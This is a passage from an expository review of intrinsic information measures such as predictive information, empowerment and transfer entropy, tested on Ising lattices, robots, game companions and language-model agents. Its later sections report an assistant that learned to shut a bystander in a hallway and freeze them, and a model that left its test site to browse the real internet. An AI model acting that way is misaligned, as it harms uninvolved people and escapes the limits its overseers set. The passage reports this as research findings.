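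In this limit, the Metropolis rule accepts every flip. The next reading is always the current one with its sign reversed, so it is fully predictable and the one-step predictive information is the full 2.03 bits. Under the Glauber rule, the site flips half the time. If its neighbours are unevenly split, which happens in 10 cases out of 16, the next reading is equally likely to be positive or negative. This leaves 0.625 bits of unpredictability and reduces the predictive information to 1.41 bits.

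So the scores of two lattices with no order, and with identical statistics at any one moment, differ by more than 0.6 bits. The high score under the Metropolis rule comes from strict alternation, like that of the metronome discussed earlier.

For intermediate couplings, one can work out the values from the known correlations between nearby spins in an infinite lattice:

| | $J \to 0$ | $J = 0.325$ | $J_c \approx 0.441$ | $J \to \infty$ |
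|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive information, Metropolis (bits) | 2.03 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Predictive information, Glauber (bits) | 1.41 | 1.54 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Mean empowerment (bits) | 0.625 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1 |

Under the Glauber rule, going from no coupling to the critical coupling changes the predictive information by only 0.2 bits. Switching to the Metropolis rule at vanishing coupling changes it by three times as much, so the choice of update rule can affect predictive information more than the degree of order does.

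The Glauber values also peak well before the critical point, at a coupling of about 0.33, where correlations between spins extend over only about two sites. At the critical point, the predictive information is lower than in a completely random lattice. Describing the peak as "close to critical" therefore overstates how near it is.

Only one site changes at each step, so a site's neighbours stay the same between its two readings. Under the Glauber rule, the site's new spin does not depend on its old one. The first reading therefore predicts only the size of the second, which depends on whether the neighbours are evenly split, split three to one or unanimous. The predictive information is exactly the entropy of these three cases. It peaks at $J=0.325$, where their shares are closest to equal, at 24%, 45% and 31%. At the critical point, the shares are 8%, 26% and 65%.

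The measure reflects how evenly three kinds of neighbourhood occur. This would change if every site had one turn to flip between the two readings. With vanishing coupling, the Glauber rule would then replace every spin with a new random one, and the predictive information would be zero instead of 1.41 bits. The Metropolis rule would flip every spin once, so each reading would be the same as before and the value would still be 2.03 bits.

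The figures for coupling near zero also hold only for a perfect sensor. Neighbouring readings differ by $2J$, which is only 0.04 at the weakest coupling above zero that Chen and Prokopenko tried. At exactly $J=0$ every reading is 0, so predictive information and empowerment are both zero. A sensor with a fixed amount of noise would blur the readings together before $J$ reached zero, so under the Metropolis rule the best coupling would no longer be close to zero.

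### Empowerment rewards neighbours who agree

A site has 1 bit of empowerment if its neighbours are unevenly split, because flipping and staying then lead to different readings. If they are evenly split, the reading is 0 whatever the site does, and it has no empowerment. The mean empowerment in bits therefore equals the probability of an uneven split. It is 10/16, or 0.625 bits, at vanishing coupling, and approaches 1 bit as the lattice aligns. The flip rule does not affect this result, because empowerment is defined for a site that can choose its action freely.

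Chen and Prokopenko are right that empowerment is highest at strong coupling, but most of the gain occurs at weaker coupling. Mean empowerment is already 0.92 bits at the critical point and exceeds 0.99 bits by $J=0.6$. A population that evolved to maximise empowerment would therefore benefit from leaving the disordered phase but gain almost nothing more by moving from $J=0.6$ to $J=2$.

The gain also depends on what a site's neighbours do rather than on how strongly the site itself conforms. If each member of a group could set its own tendency to align, it would benefit from having neighbours that conform, whether or not it conformed itself. Chen and Prokopenko vary a single $J$ for the whole lattice, so their comparison identifies the coupling that is best for an average site. Selection on individuals could move the group away from that optimum, as with the prey that Klamser and Romanczuk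 simulated.

A longer horizon would probably change the result too. Suppose a site acts freely once, and the lattice then follows the Glauber rule until every site has been updated. At strong coupling, the neighbours of a flipped site almost certainly keep their direction and flip it back, undoing its action. At near-zero coupling, random flips erase the action. Empowerment over this horizon would be close to zero at both extremes and higher somewhere in between. Empowerment therefore favours complete order partly because it is measured over only one step.

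### The free-energy result leaves out the preferences

Chen and Prokopenko took their free-energy score from Biehl and colleagues and used only what they call its intrinsic component:

$$-F = -H(S_{t+1}\mid W_{t+1},a_t)$$

This is the ambiguity term of expected free energy with its sign reversed. When the coupling is close to zero, knowing the magnetisation of the whole lattice barely helps to predict the energy of a single site, so the score is about −2.03 bits. When the coupling is strong, the site's energy reading is always $-4J$, so the score reaches its maximum of zero, as it would for any sensor whose reading never changes.

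Chen and Prokopenko interpret this result to mean that what a site senses matches the state of the lattice, so the site is more likely to predict the overall direction correctly. But reversing every spin leaves every site's energy unchanged, so a site cannot determine from its energy whether the lattice points up or down. The ambiguity is low because there is no variation in energy left to sense.

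The full measure also includes expected information gain. If all five readings are equally preferred, it is

$$G = \log_2 5 - I(W;S\mid a)$$

The information gain is close to zero at very weak coupling, where observing one site gives almost no information about the average of 2,500 spins, and also at strong coupling, where the reading is constant. The best coupling must therefore lie in between, probably near the critical point, where the strength of the magnetisation varies most and a site with many aligned neighbours is some evidence of strong magnetisation. So with flat preferences, including the missing term would move the optimum away from complete order.

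Preferences could move it again. Suppose a site expects one of the five readings with a probability of 96% and each of the others with 1%:

| Preferred reading | $G$ as $J \to 0$ (bits) | $G$ as $J \to \infty$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All neighbours agree with the site | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Neighbours evenly split | 4.2 | 6.6 |

A low $G$ is better, so a site that prefers agreement does best with strong coupling, while one that prefers an even split does better in a random lattice than in an ordered one. The comparison therefore does not determine which degree of order the hybrid measure favours.

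### Efficiency and the whole lattice

Thermodynamic efficiency is the only one of the four measures that peaks near the critical coupling under both rules, because, like empowerment, it depends only on the equilibrium distribution. In the 50-by-50 lattice, the peak was slightly above the critical coupling, and it moved closer as the lattice grew.

Chen and Prokopenko estimated the entropy per site from small blocks:

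$$S \approx S_4 - 2S_2 + S_1$$

Here $S_4$ is the entropy of a block of four spins, $S_2$ that of a neighbouring pair and $S_1$ that of a single spin. The approximation is correct at both extremes of order. It gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 bit for random spins and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 bits for a fully aligned lattice that is equally likely to point either way. Between these extremes, it captures long-range order only as far as that order shows up in small blocks.

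Efficiency differs from the other measures partly because it describes the whole lattice, whereas Chen and Prokopenko computed the other three for an average site. Some purely informational measures of the whole lattice, which do not involve work, also peak at the critical point.

The best-established example is multi-information, which extends mutual information to many variables:

$$M = \sum_i H(\sigma_i) - H(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N)$$

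Multi-information measures how much less uncertain the configuration is than it would be if the spins were independent. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) describes a calculation by Erb and Ay in which the multi-information of the two-dimensional Ising model has a sharp peak at the critical temperature. The exact solution gives 0.37 bits per spin at $J=0.4$, 0.56 at the critical point and 0.04 at $J=0.5$. The value falls quickly in the ordered phase because most spins point the same way, so each spin is easy to predict and knowing the others adds little.

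This peak depends on considering one direction of magnetisation at a time, as Erb and Ay did. The magnetisation of a finite lattice occasionally reverses. In a record long enough to contain both directions equally often, each spin has an entropy of 1 bit at every coupling, so the multi-information equals the predictability gain relative to a random lattice. For 2,500 fully aligned spins this is 2,499 bits, the largest possible value. The multi-information is therefore highest at either the critical point or complete order, depending on the length of the record.

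Exact values are available for very few systems. *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet* (2026) therefore estimates a similar quantity by compressing an image of the lattice and comparing its compressed size with that of a shuffled copy. Shuffling destroys the spatial correlations, so the difference in size measures the structure. This difference also peaks at the critical temperature.

The evidence on excess entropy, which Prokopenko and colleagues adapted for their robotic snake, is less clear-cut. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* found that it was highest at the critical temperature in simulations of a 100-by-100 lattice. *Information theoretic approach to ground-state phase transitions* (2012) found a peak slightly inside the disordered phase for frustrated magnets, in which no arrangement of the spins satisfies every interaction at once. It reports that earlier studies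 of the ordinary Ising model had found the same. In those frustrated magnets, the peak of the multi-information did move to the critical point as the lattices grew.

Such differences arise partly because excess entropy can be defined in several ways in two dimensions. *Structural Information in Two-Dimensional Patterns* gives three definitions. The first measures how fast entropy estimates converge as patches get larger, the second measures the part of a patch's entropy that grows more slowly than its area, and the third is the mutual information between two halves of the lattice.

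*Mutual information in classical spin models* (2010) found that the third definition does not peak at the critical point, even though correlations extend furthest there. *Information theoretic aspects of the two-dimensional Ising model* (2012) reports that the mutual information between the halves of a long cylinder peaks above the critical temperature. The peak seems to get sharper as the cylinder gets wider, but it doesn't seem to move towards the critical temperature. So even measures of the whole lattice that leave out energy and embodiment favour different degrees of order, though they differ much less than the site-level measures do.

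### Information flow peaks before the transition

Mutual information between spins at one moment does not reveal how they affect each other over time. Transfer entropy is meant to capture this. *Information Flow in First-Order Potts Model Phase Transition* (2018) defines it, for an influence of $Y$ on $X$, as

$$T_{Y\to X} = H(X_t\mid X_{t-1}) - H(X_t\mid X_{t-1},Y_{t-1})$$

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of $Y$ helps to predict $X$ once the past of $X$ is known, so a spin that merely alternates contributes nothing. At vanishing coupling, transfer entropy is zero under both flip rules, because a spin's own past already determines its next state under the Metropolis rule, and nothing determines it under the Glauber rule. *Rényi Information flow in the Ising model with single-spin dynamics* (2014) confirms that transfer entropy behaves similarly under the two rules across the transition.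 It therefore depends less on the flip rule than one-step predictive information does.

In *A commentary on Information flow in a kinetic Ising model*, Barnett, Lizier and colleagues (2013) report that the transfer entropy they computed from the whole lattice to a single spin peaked in the disordered phase. This surprised them because almost everything interesting in the Ising model happens at the critical temperature. *Anatomy of a Spin* (2015) puts the peak at a temperature of about 2.354, compared with a critical value of 2.269. The peak corresponds to a coupling of 0.425, about 4% below the critical coupling. The average mutual information between spins and the transfer entropy between individual pairs of neighbours both peak exactly at the transition.

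Barnett and colleagues were looking for a warning sign rather than a utility. In their examples, order is harmful. Traders who all sell at once cause a market crash, and neurons that fire in step cause some epileptic seizures. Mutual information keeps rising until the crash happens, but global transfer entropy would start to fall before then. If a group did benefit from information flow, it would do best slightly short of the transition.

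It is debatable whether transfer entropy measures flow. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, show with simple examples that it can overestimate the flow between two processes. One difficulty is that it does not separate the influence of one variable from the joint influence of several. *Anatomy of a Spin* raises the same concern but treats it as irrelevant to the Ising model, where spins interact only in pairs. It also uses a measure that needs no flip rule, the share of each spin's randomness that reappears in correlations with other spins. This share seems to peak at the same temperature, which supports the location of the peak.

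Other measures that distinguish kinds of dependence show a similar split. *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions* (2019) measures the information that two spins give about a third in a 512 by 512 lattice. Redundancy, the information that either spin provides alone, peaks at the critical point, while synergy, the information available only from both together, peaks in the disordered phase. The lattice's finite size does not cause the synergy peak. *Multiscale complexity of two-dimensional Ising systems with short-range, ferromagnetic interactions* (2025) reports that structure at many scales appears only in the critical region, whereas complexity due to pairs of spins is highest in the disordered phase.

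These results may not carry over to flocks. Brown (2018), in *Information Flow in Finite Flocks*, measured global transfer entropy in the Vicsek model, where noise plays the role of temperature. Global transfer entropy peaked at the transition when observation times were short, but when they were long it had no peak on the disordered side and hardly changed from the transition down to very low noise. In the latter case, a flock that maximised global transfer entropy would have little reason to be at the transition rather than almost completely aligned, although in the Ising model the same quantity favours slight disorder.

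## How far the measures are independent of the domain

Supporters of these measures often call them universal, which can mean three things. One is that anybody can write down the formula for any system. Another is that the measure's value does not depend on how the researcher describes the system. The most ambitious is that an agent that maximises the measure will behave usefully in any environment.

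The claim about the formula is true but weak, because one can also write down the negative of empowerment for any system, and an agent that maximised that would walk into corners. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton rely on this claim in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* when they call empowerment "domain-independent and universal". Aubret and colleagues come closer to the ambitious claim when they say that intrinsic motivation generalises easily across environments because it needs no expert supervision.

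### Relabelling, merging and noise

Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one change of scale, just as it does under relabelling. A thermometer carries as much information in Fahrenheit as in Celsius, and a sensor that reports the logarithm of a distance carries as much as one that reports the distance.

Merging states, by contrast, can lower mutual information but never raise it, and the size of the drop depends on which states the researcher merges. Suppose a sensor repeatedly reads 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, so its one-step predictive information is 2 bits. If a researcher records only whether each reading is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), the repeating pattern is low, low, high, high, and the one-step value falls to zero. If the researcher instead records only whether each reading is odd or even, the readings strictly alternate and the value is 1 bit.

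Merging can also change which places an agent prefers. The grid agent from the discussion of empowerment can stay put or move one cell in four directions. Its one-step empowerment, in bits, depends on what its sensor reports:

| Sensor reports | Open floor | Beside north wall | Beside east wall | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact cell | 2.32 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Only the column | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
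| Only the colour of the cell, on a chessboard floor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that senses columns moves away from the east wall but not from the north wall, while one that senses only colours has no reason to leave the corner.

Expected free energy has the same weakness, even when the preference stays fixed. The hungry bird, whose preferred probability of being fed was 0.9, chose the familiar field over the unexplored hedge. Suppose a researcher now distinguishes nine kinds of food and assigns a preferred probability of 0.1 to each kind and to hunger. The preferred probability of being fed is still 0.9. But all ten outcomes are now equally preferred, so only information gain can affect the choice, and the bird flies to the hedge.

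With continuous quantities, the noise level is part of the definition too. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, an agent with a signal power $P$ of 3 and a noise power $N$ of 1 has 1 bit of empowerment. If its sensor reports an angle in radians, converting the readings to degrees makes the signal power about 3,283 times as large, and a researcher who leaves $N$ at 1 will get 6.6 bits. Converting the noise as well fixes this, but requires knowing how noisy the real sensor is.

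The noise level can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent can control one quantity strongly in place A, with $P=100$, and two independent quantities weakly in place B, with $P=3$ for each. At $N=1$, A gives 3.3 bits and B gives 2.0. At $N=0.01$, A gives 6.6 bits and B gives 8.2, so an agent with precise sensors should choose B, where it can control two quantities.

In *Generalising thermodynamic efficiency of interactions*, Chen, Ay and Prokopenko acknowledge that the choice of observables, control parameters and coordinates can all affect the value of thermodynamic efficiency. With one control parameter, stretching its scale leaves the efficiency unchanged, because the slopes of entropy and work change by the same factor. With two, the efficiency depends on what is held fixed. For example, raising the coupling $J$ of a magnet at a constant field $h$ generally gives a different efficiency from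 raising it at a constant ratio $h/J$.

Chen, Ay and Prokopenko also concede that estimating efficiency requires a particular resolution, but they argue that efficiency guides the system's behaviour independently of any observer. That is plausible for a lattice of spins, since each spin has two states, but harder to accept for a swarm, whose headings Crosato and colleagues had to sort into bins of 4 degrees.

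### The reply from embodiment

Defenders of these measures reply that the dependence on sensors and actions is intended. Guckelsberger and colleagues point out that a curious mouse and a curious bird would behave differently because their bodies and surroundings differ, even though the same motivation drives both. Salge and colleagues give the example of fish in permanent darkness. These fish gain no empowerment from eyes, because nothing they do can change what their eyes register. They would gain some from hearing, especially if they made sounds and listened for the echoes. Because empowerment depends on the fish's senses, it can help explain which of them are worth having.

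This reply works well wherever the description is a fact about a body. A biologist can test whether a bird can tell two positions apart, and it is right for the answer to affect the bird's score. The agent that sees only chessboard colours can't perceive any more influence in the middle of the room than in the corner. Differences in sensors may also explain why Shah and colleagues' flock split into opposing streams while Charlesworth and Turner's stayed together, which on this view would not count against the measure.

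But researchers also make choices that an agent's body does not determine. They cannot find the right number of bins by examining a flock. A magnet has no sensors, so researchers must assign them, and its predictive information then depends on both that assignment and the flip rule. The horizon is a harder case, because a body limits how far ahead an agent can predict but does not determine how far ahead it should look.

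### How the horizon reverses a ranking

Suppose an agent stands between two doors, each of which will lock once the agent goes through. One leads to the centre of a closed room of 3 by 3 cells and the other to the middle of a very long corridor, one cell wide. The agent senses its exact cell and moves as before. In the room it can reach five cells within one step and all nine within two, so its empowerment stays at $\log_2 9$ for any larger number of steps. In the corridor it can reach $2n+1$ cells within $n$ steps.

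| Horizon (steps) | Room (bits) | Corridor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 3.17 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 3.17 | 4.39 |

An agent that looks up to three steps ahead locks itself in the room. With a horizon of five or more steps, it takes the corridor. It has the same legs and eyes in both cases. The right choice depends on things the measure leaves out, such as whether there is food at the end of the corridor.

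Guckelsberger and colleagues ran into this problem in a computer game, where they wanted a companion character to help a player through a dungeon without being explicitly programmed to help. With a horizon of two moves, the companion's own empowerment was low in corridors. If it had maximised only that, it would have stayed in the middle of a room while the player walked on. They therefore had it maximise a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own (0.2) and its influence on what the player senses (0.3). The last term made it follow the player through the corridor.

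A character in the game could act normally until it lost its last health point, so its empowerment reflected death but not injury. As a result, the companion defended the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. Guckelsberger and colleagues solved this by making a character's actions fail more often in the calculation as its health declined. The companion also tended to keep out of the player's line of fire, because its calculation treated being shot by the player as just as likely as any other player action. They removed such fatal actions from the companion's predictions.

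These repairs are sensible, and the same ones worked in every scenario they tried. In one, the companion sacrificed itself to save a player with one health point left. But they chose the weights by experiment and say that these might not suit another game. The expectation that allies will not shoot one another also comes from knowledge of games, and would be wrong in some of them. So their experiments support a modest version of the ambitious claim, that a designer can get useful behaviour from empowerment with less work than specifying it directly.

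### One member's gain, another's loss

Applying a measure to a group requires a further choice, because the formula for one agent does not determine how to combine the scores of many. Take two agents with a signal power of 3 and sensor noise of 1, and let each one's potential actions interfere with the other at full strength. The noise at each sensor rises to 4, so each agent has

$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\tfrac34\right)\approx 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

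and together they have 0.81. If one of them lost its motor, the other would have 1 bit. The total would rise although one agent had lost all its influence. Somebody who measured the group's benefit by adding up its members' empowerment would have to recommend disabling one of them. Somebody who went by the worst-off member would recommend the opposite.

Neither agent would disable itself, so agents that each maximise their own information do not necessarily reach the state with the highest total for the group. Klamser and Romanczuk found the same mismatch in simulated prey, with survival in place of information.

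Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied a conflict that arises when a third party maximises someone else's empowerment. They simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant does not know what either person wants. It learns to increase the user's empowerment, which it estimates by assuming that the user moves at random. The user and the bystander do not compete. In the main version of the task, each earns a separate reward for touching a key and then reaching a star, and both can stand on the star at once.

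In one world the assistant could push and pull boxes. It learned to push a box into a narrow hallway, which gave the user more room and shut the bystander in. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant never pulled the box back, because its objective did not include the bystander. In another world it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so more often as training went on.

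Yang and colleagues tried four objectives: estimated empowerment, the variance of the user's final states, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of those states. The bystander lost influence under all four, so the result did not depend on a particular formula.

They then generated 110 versions of the push-and-pull world with different positions for the key and the star. The assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant could not block the way with the box. This does not show that such harm is nearly universal, because all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant's objective does not depend on goals. Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand and say that the effect requires a bottleneck. But hallways are fairly common, and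 one convincing example is enough to refute the idea that maximising a measure without goals cannot harm anyone.

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 troublesome layouts, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before, while the bystander earned more. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each bit of a bystander's empowerment relative to a bit of the user's.

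### How much data the estimates need

All the small examples so far have used known probabilities. In practice, researchers usually have to estimate them, and the effort this takes varies enormously between domains. An agent with five actions has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. Trying each ten-step sequence a hundred times would take about a billion runs. The number of possible sensor readings also grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Sorting the position of each of the 17 joints in Martius and colleagues' simulated humanoid into only four bins gives about 17 billion possible readings.

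Too little data also biases the result upwards, because chance coincidences look like dependence. When researchers estimate the mutual information of two unrelated variables by simple counting, the expected error is roughly

$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\text{ bits}$$

where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the numbers of states and $N$ is the number of observations. For two variables with four states each, 150 observations give a spurious 0.04 bits. With 15 observations the formula is no longer accurate, but the error is about half a bit. A measure of coordination can therefore come out well above zero for agents that ignore each other completely.

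Approximations reduce the effort but add their own assumptions. Shah and colleagues avoid counting by assuming proportional responses and normally distributed noise. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead trained a neural network, since the agents' observations can include web pages, which are too numerous to list.

Their method, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network then learns to pick out what the agent really observed later from among observations taken from other runs. It learns to do this once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate:

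$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(o_t,a_t,o_*) - g(o_t,o_*)\big]$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the current observation and action, $o_*$ is the later observation, and $f$ and $g$ are the network's scores with and without the action. The delay between $o_t$ and $o_*$ is random, and longer delays are less likely.

Effective empowerment, as Song and colleagues call it, measures how much an agent's actual choices affect what follows. Unlike the empowerment of Klyubin and colleagues, it does not involve a search for the best distribution of actions. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the effective empowerment of agents on a small grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The grid, the possible moves and the observations stayed the same, so the agents' channel capacity had not changed, but they had become worse at using it.

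Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two puzzles small enough for direct counting, a 5 by 5 grid and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates ranked the states much as direct counting did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. They then varied the wording, so that "agent is located at x=2,y=1" might become "agent stands at x,y=2,1". In principle, random rewording has no effect on mutual information. But direct counting treats each new wording as a separate state, which leaves too little data for each one. Its typical error rose to 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the tower, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. A learned description can therefore make the measure less dependent on wording than a literal one, although the measure then depends on which texts the network treats as equivalent.

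### Measurements on language-model agents

Song and colleagues tested whether effective empowerment could serve as a proxy for an agent's general ability, so that evaluators would not have to write a test for every skill. They ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on four kinds of simulated website. On three of them (a code-hosting service, a discussion forum and a shop's administration pages), models with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. This relation did not hold for ordinary shopping, perhaps because those tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

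The score did not always match performance. The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the forum tasks but scored high because it left the test site and browsed the real internet in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test with airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their performance. With retail tasks, which the models completed only 3 to 7% of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid request, each of which produced its own error message. The formula was working as defined, since an agent that can choose which error message to read does influence its future observations, but that influence did not reflect ability at the tasks.

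The measure detected an important event that carried no reward. Song and colleagues changed the shop so that agents had to find a user name and password before they could administer it. GPT-4o, one of the four models, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. Song and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something. But true mutual information is never negative, so the negative score is an approximation error, about a third the size of the score for valid details.

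*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) examines whether groups of language-model agents coordinate or merely act side by side. Groups of ten played a guessing game in which each agent named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so some have to adjust while others hold still.

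Riedl looked for synergy in what pairs of agents reveal about the future. If the next total is high exactly when two agents guess differently, for instance, one agent's guess predicts nothing and both together predict everything. One of the tests applies the same idea to the whole group:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

where $V$ is the group's total error and $X_k$ the guess of agent $k$. A positive value means that the total predicts its own future better than the separate agents do when one adds up their contributions. But ten agents that alternate in unison between high and low would score 1 − 10 = −9 bits, because the sum counts the same information ten times. A group in perfect step is highly ordered in the sense of predictability gain and does as badly as possible on this test. Riedl acknowledges that shared information can hide synergy here and therefore uses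 several tests.

The games were short, so bias from small samples was a serious threat. Riedl sorted the guesses into just two bins, added half a count to every cell of the tables, and compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle mixed up the agents' identities, and the other shifted their records in time relative to one another. These are reasonable precautions. The number of bins is again the researcher's choice, but Riedl also repeated the analysis with three.

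The groups showed signs of synergy under all the instructions tested. With plain instructions, the agents' behaviour had structure over time but little alignment with one another. Giving each agent a different personality produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, these differences began to complement each other in ways that helped with the task. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews these experiments, performance improved only when the agents combined such differences with a shared direction. The game makes that outcome likely because it is designed so that identical behaviour fails. The same combination could hurt performance in a task where everyone has to do the same thing at the same time, such as lifting a load.

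## What adding an external target gains and loses

A designer who wants a swarm to build a wall or search a building has to specify that target somewhere, because no intrinsic measure includes it. There are four main ways to combine a target with an intrinsic measure:

1. Add the measure to the reward for the task, multiplied by a weight.
2. Maximise one of the two and require the other to stay above a minimum.
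3. Score every candidate behaviour on both, and discard only those that some other candidate matches or beats on both.
4. Train the agents on the intrinsic measure first and set the task afterwards.

According to Aubret and colleagues, the weighted sum is the main approach in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. It looks harmless, but the weight can decide everything. Suppose a foraging robot can work in one of three places, and its score is the number of berries it finds per hour plus $w$ times its empowerment in bits:

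| Place | Berries per hour | Empowerment (bits) | Score, $w=0.5$ | Score, $w=2$ | Score, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Edge of the clearing | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Open field | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 15 |

The robot works in the thicket if the weight is below 1 and at the edge of the clearing if it is between 1 and 4. Above 4 it goes to the open field and finds nothing.

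Neither quantity implies a correct weight, because there is no natural way to convert between bits and berries. If each berry has a mass of 3 grams and the designer counts grams, a weight of 2 puts the robot in the thicket instead of at the edge. The number of bits also depends on the horizon and the sensors. If the designer counts berries and keeps the weight at 2, a longer horizon that tripled all three empowerment values would send the robot to the open field. Active inference avoids a separate weight by expressing preferences as probabilities, but the sharpness of the preference then acts as the weight.

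A constraint replaces the weight with a threshold, which must also be chosen but can select behaviour that a weighted sum cannot. If the edge of the clearing offered only 2 berries an hour, it would not score highest at any weight. The thicket would score highest at weights below 2.5, and the open field at weights above 2.5. A robot required to keep at least 2 bits of empowerment would still choose the edge.

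Aubret and colleagues also point out that many intrinsic rewards change over time. A reward for novelty shrinks as the agent gets to know a place, so the best behaviour keeps shifting and the agent generally can't settle on one optimal policy.

### Faster learning, but no better results

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tested the weighted sum on three simulated tasks. They set the weight as a percentage of the largest possible task reward, which makes it comparable between tasks but doesn't determine which percentage is right. In each update, called a batch, their learning method changes a controller's parameters at random in two opposite directions, tries both versions, and shifts the parameters towards the better one.

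In the first task, a cart had to swing up a pole and keep it upright near the centre of a track. Zahedi and colleagues chose this task because success conflicts with maximising predictive information, which is zero if the pole's angle never changes. With the best of four network designs, giving predictive information a small weight sped up learning over the first 4,000 of 10,000 batches, but most of the lead then disappeared. They conclude that predictive information brought no significant benefit. In the second task, a six-legged robot had to walk as far as possible, and predictive information made no noticeable difference at any weight. Every small improvement in walking already earned more reward, so the robot needed no other guidance.

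The third task was much harder. Another six-legged robot started inside a walled trap and got no reward until it was out. The researchers counted the batches it took, on average, to learn to get 5 metres beyond the walls:

| Height of the walls | Task reward only | With predictive information (weight 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The intrinsic term helped most where the task reward gave the least guidance. But by the end of training, robots with the added term did no better than the others, and some did worse. This is likely when the two terms are added with constant weights, because the robot keeps giving up task reward to gain bits even after it has learned the task, just as the forager at the edge of the clearing gives up a berry every hour.

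Zahedi and colleagues also ran all three tasks with predictive information replaced by the entropy of the sensor readings, which rewards variety whether or not it is predictable. Entropy did at least as well in every task. The speed-up in the trap therefore seems to come from variety, and there is little sign that predictability helped. For the pole, the researchers suspect that rewarding predictability was a hindrance. The pole's movement is regular whatever the controller does, so the term that penalizes unpredictability could only dampen exploration.

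They advise against a constant weighted sum with this kind of learning and suggest shrinking the weight over time. They had avoided shrinking it because a motivation for open-ended learning should not fade. A robot that stops valuing variety may do its present task better but be less ready for the next one.

Recent results for language-model agents differ on how much the weight matters. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a curiosity reward for agents that handle both images and text. Weights between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, while 0.5 distracted the agent from its task and very low weights encouraged too little exploration. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the weight mattered much less in a simulated chemistry task that involved mixing paint. Halving or doubling it, or substituting another novelty reward, changed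 the speed and stability of learning but hardly affected the final result. Without any intrinsic reward, however, performance levelled off at a lower point.

That last result differs from the trap experiment, where the robots without an intrinsic term eventually caught up. The paper suggests that without the bonus, the language-model agent's behaviour became too uniform. An intrinsic reward may therefore improve the final result only when the learner would otherwise stop exploring too soon. The comparison is loose, because the language-model agents were rewarded for curiosity or novelty rather than for predictive information or empowerment.

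Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that adding intrinsic rewards to the external reward makes it hard to work out which actions earned a reward. Their method uses several intrinsic rewards to choose the direction of learning but optimises the policy for the external reward alone. They report that it performed better, with less experience, than the methods they compared it to.

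### Growing a shape from a single cell

In *Empowered Neural Cellular Automata*, Grasso and Bongard (2022) kept the objectives separate, so they did not have to weight one against the other. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all run the same small neural network. The network takes as input which of a cell's neighbours are alive and what signals they emit, and determines whether the cell lives, what signal it sends and whether it copies itself into neighbouring positions. Starting from one cell, the automaton had 50 steps to grow into a square on a 25 by 25 grid.

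Grasso and Bongard measured empowerment as the mutual information between the signals that all the cells sent in the first half of this period and those they received in the second half. This is closer to Song and colleagues' effective empowerment than to a channel capacity.

They compared four sets of objectives, each in 25 evolutionary runs of 2,000 generations:

| Objectives | Purpose of the comparison |
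|---|---|
| Shape | Task alone |
| Shape and empowerment | Task with the intrinsic measure |
| Shape in the first half and shape in the second half | Task with an extra objective but no intrinsic measure |
| Empowerment | Intrinsic measure alone |

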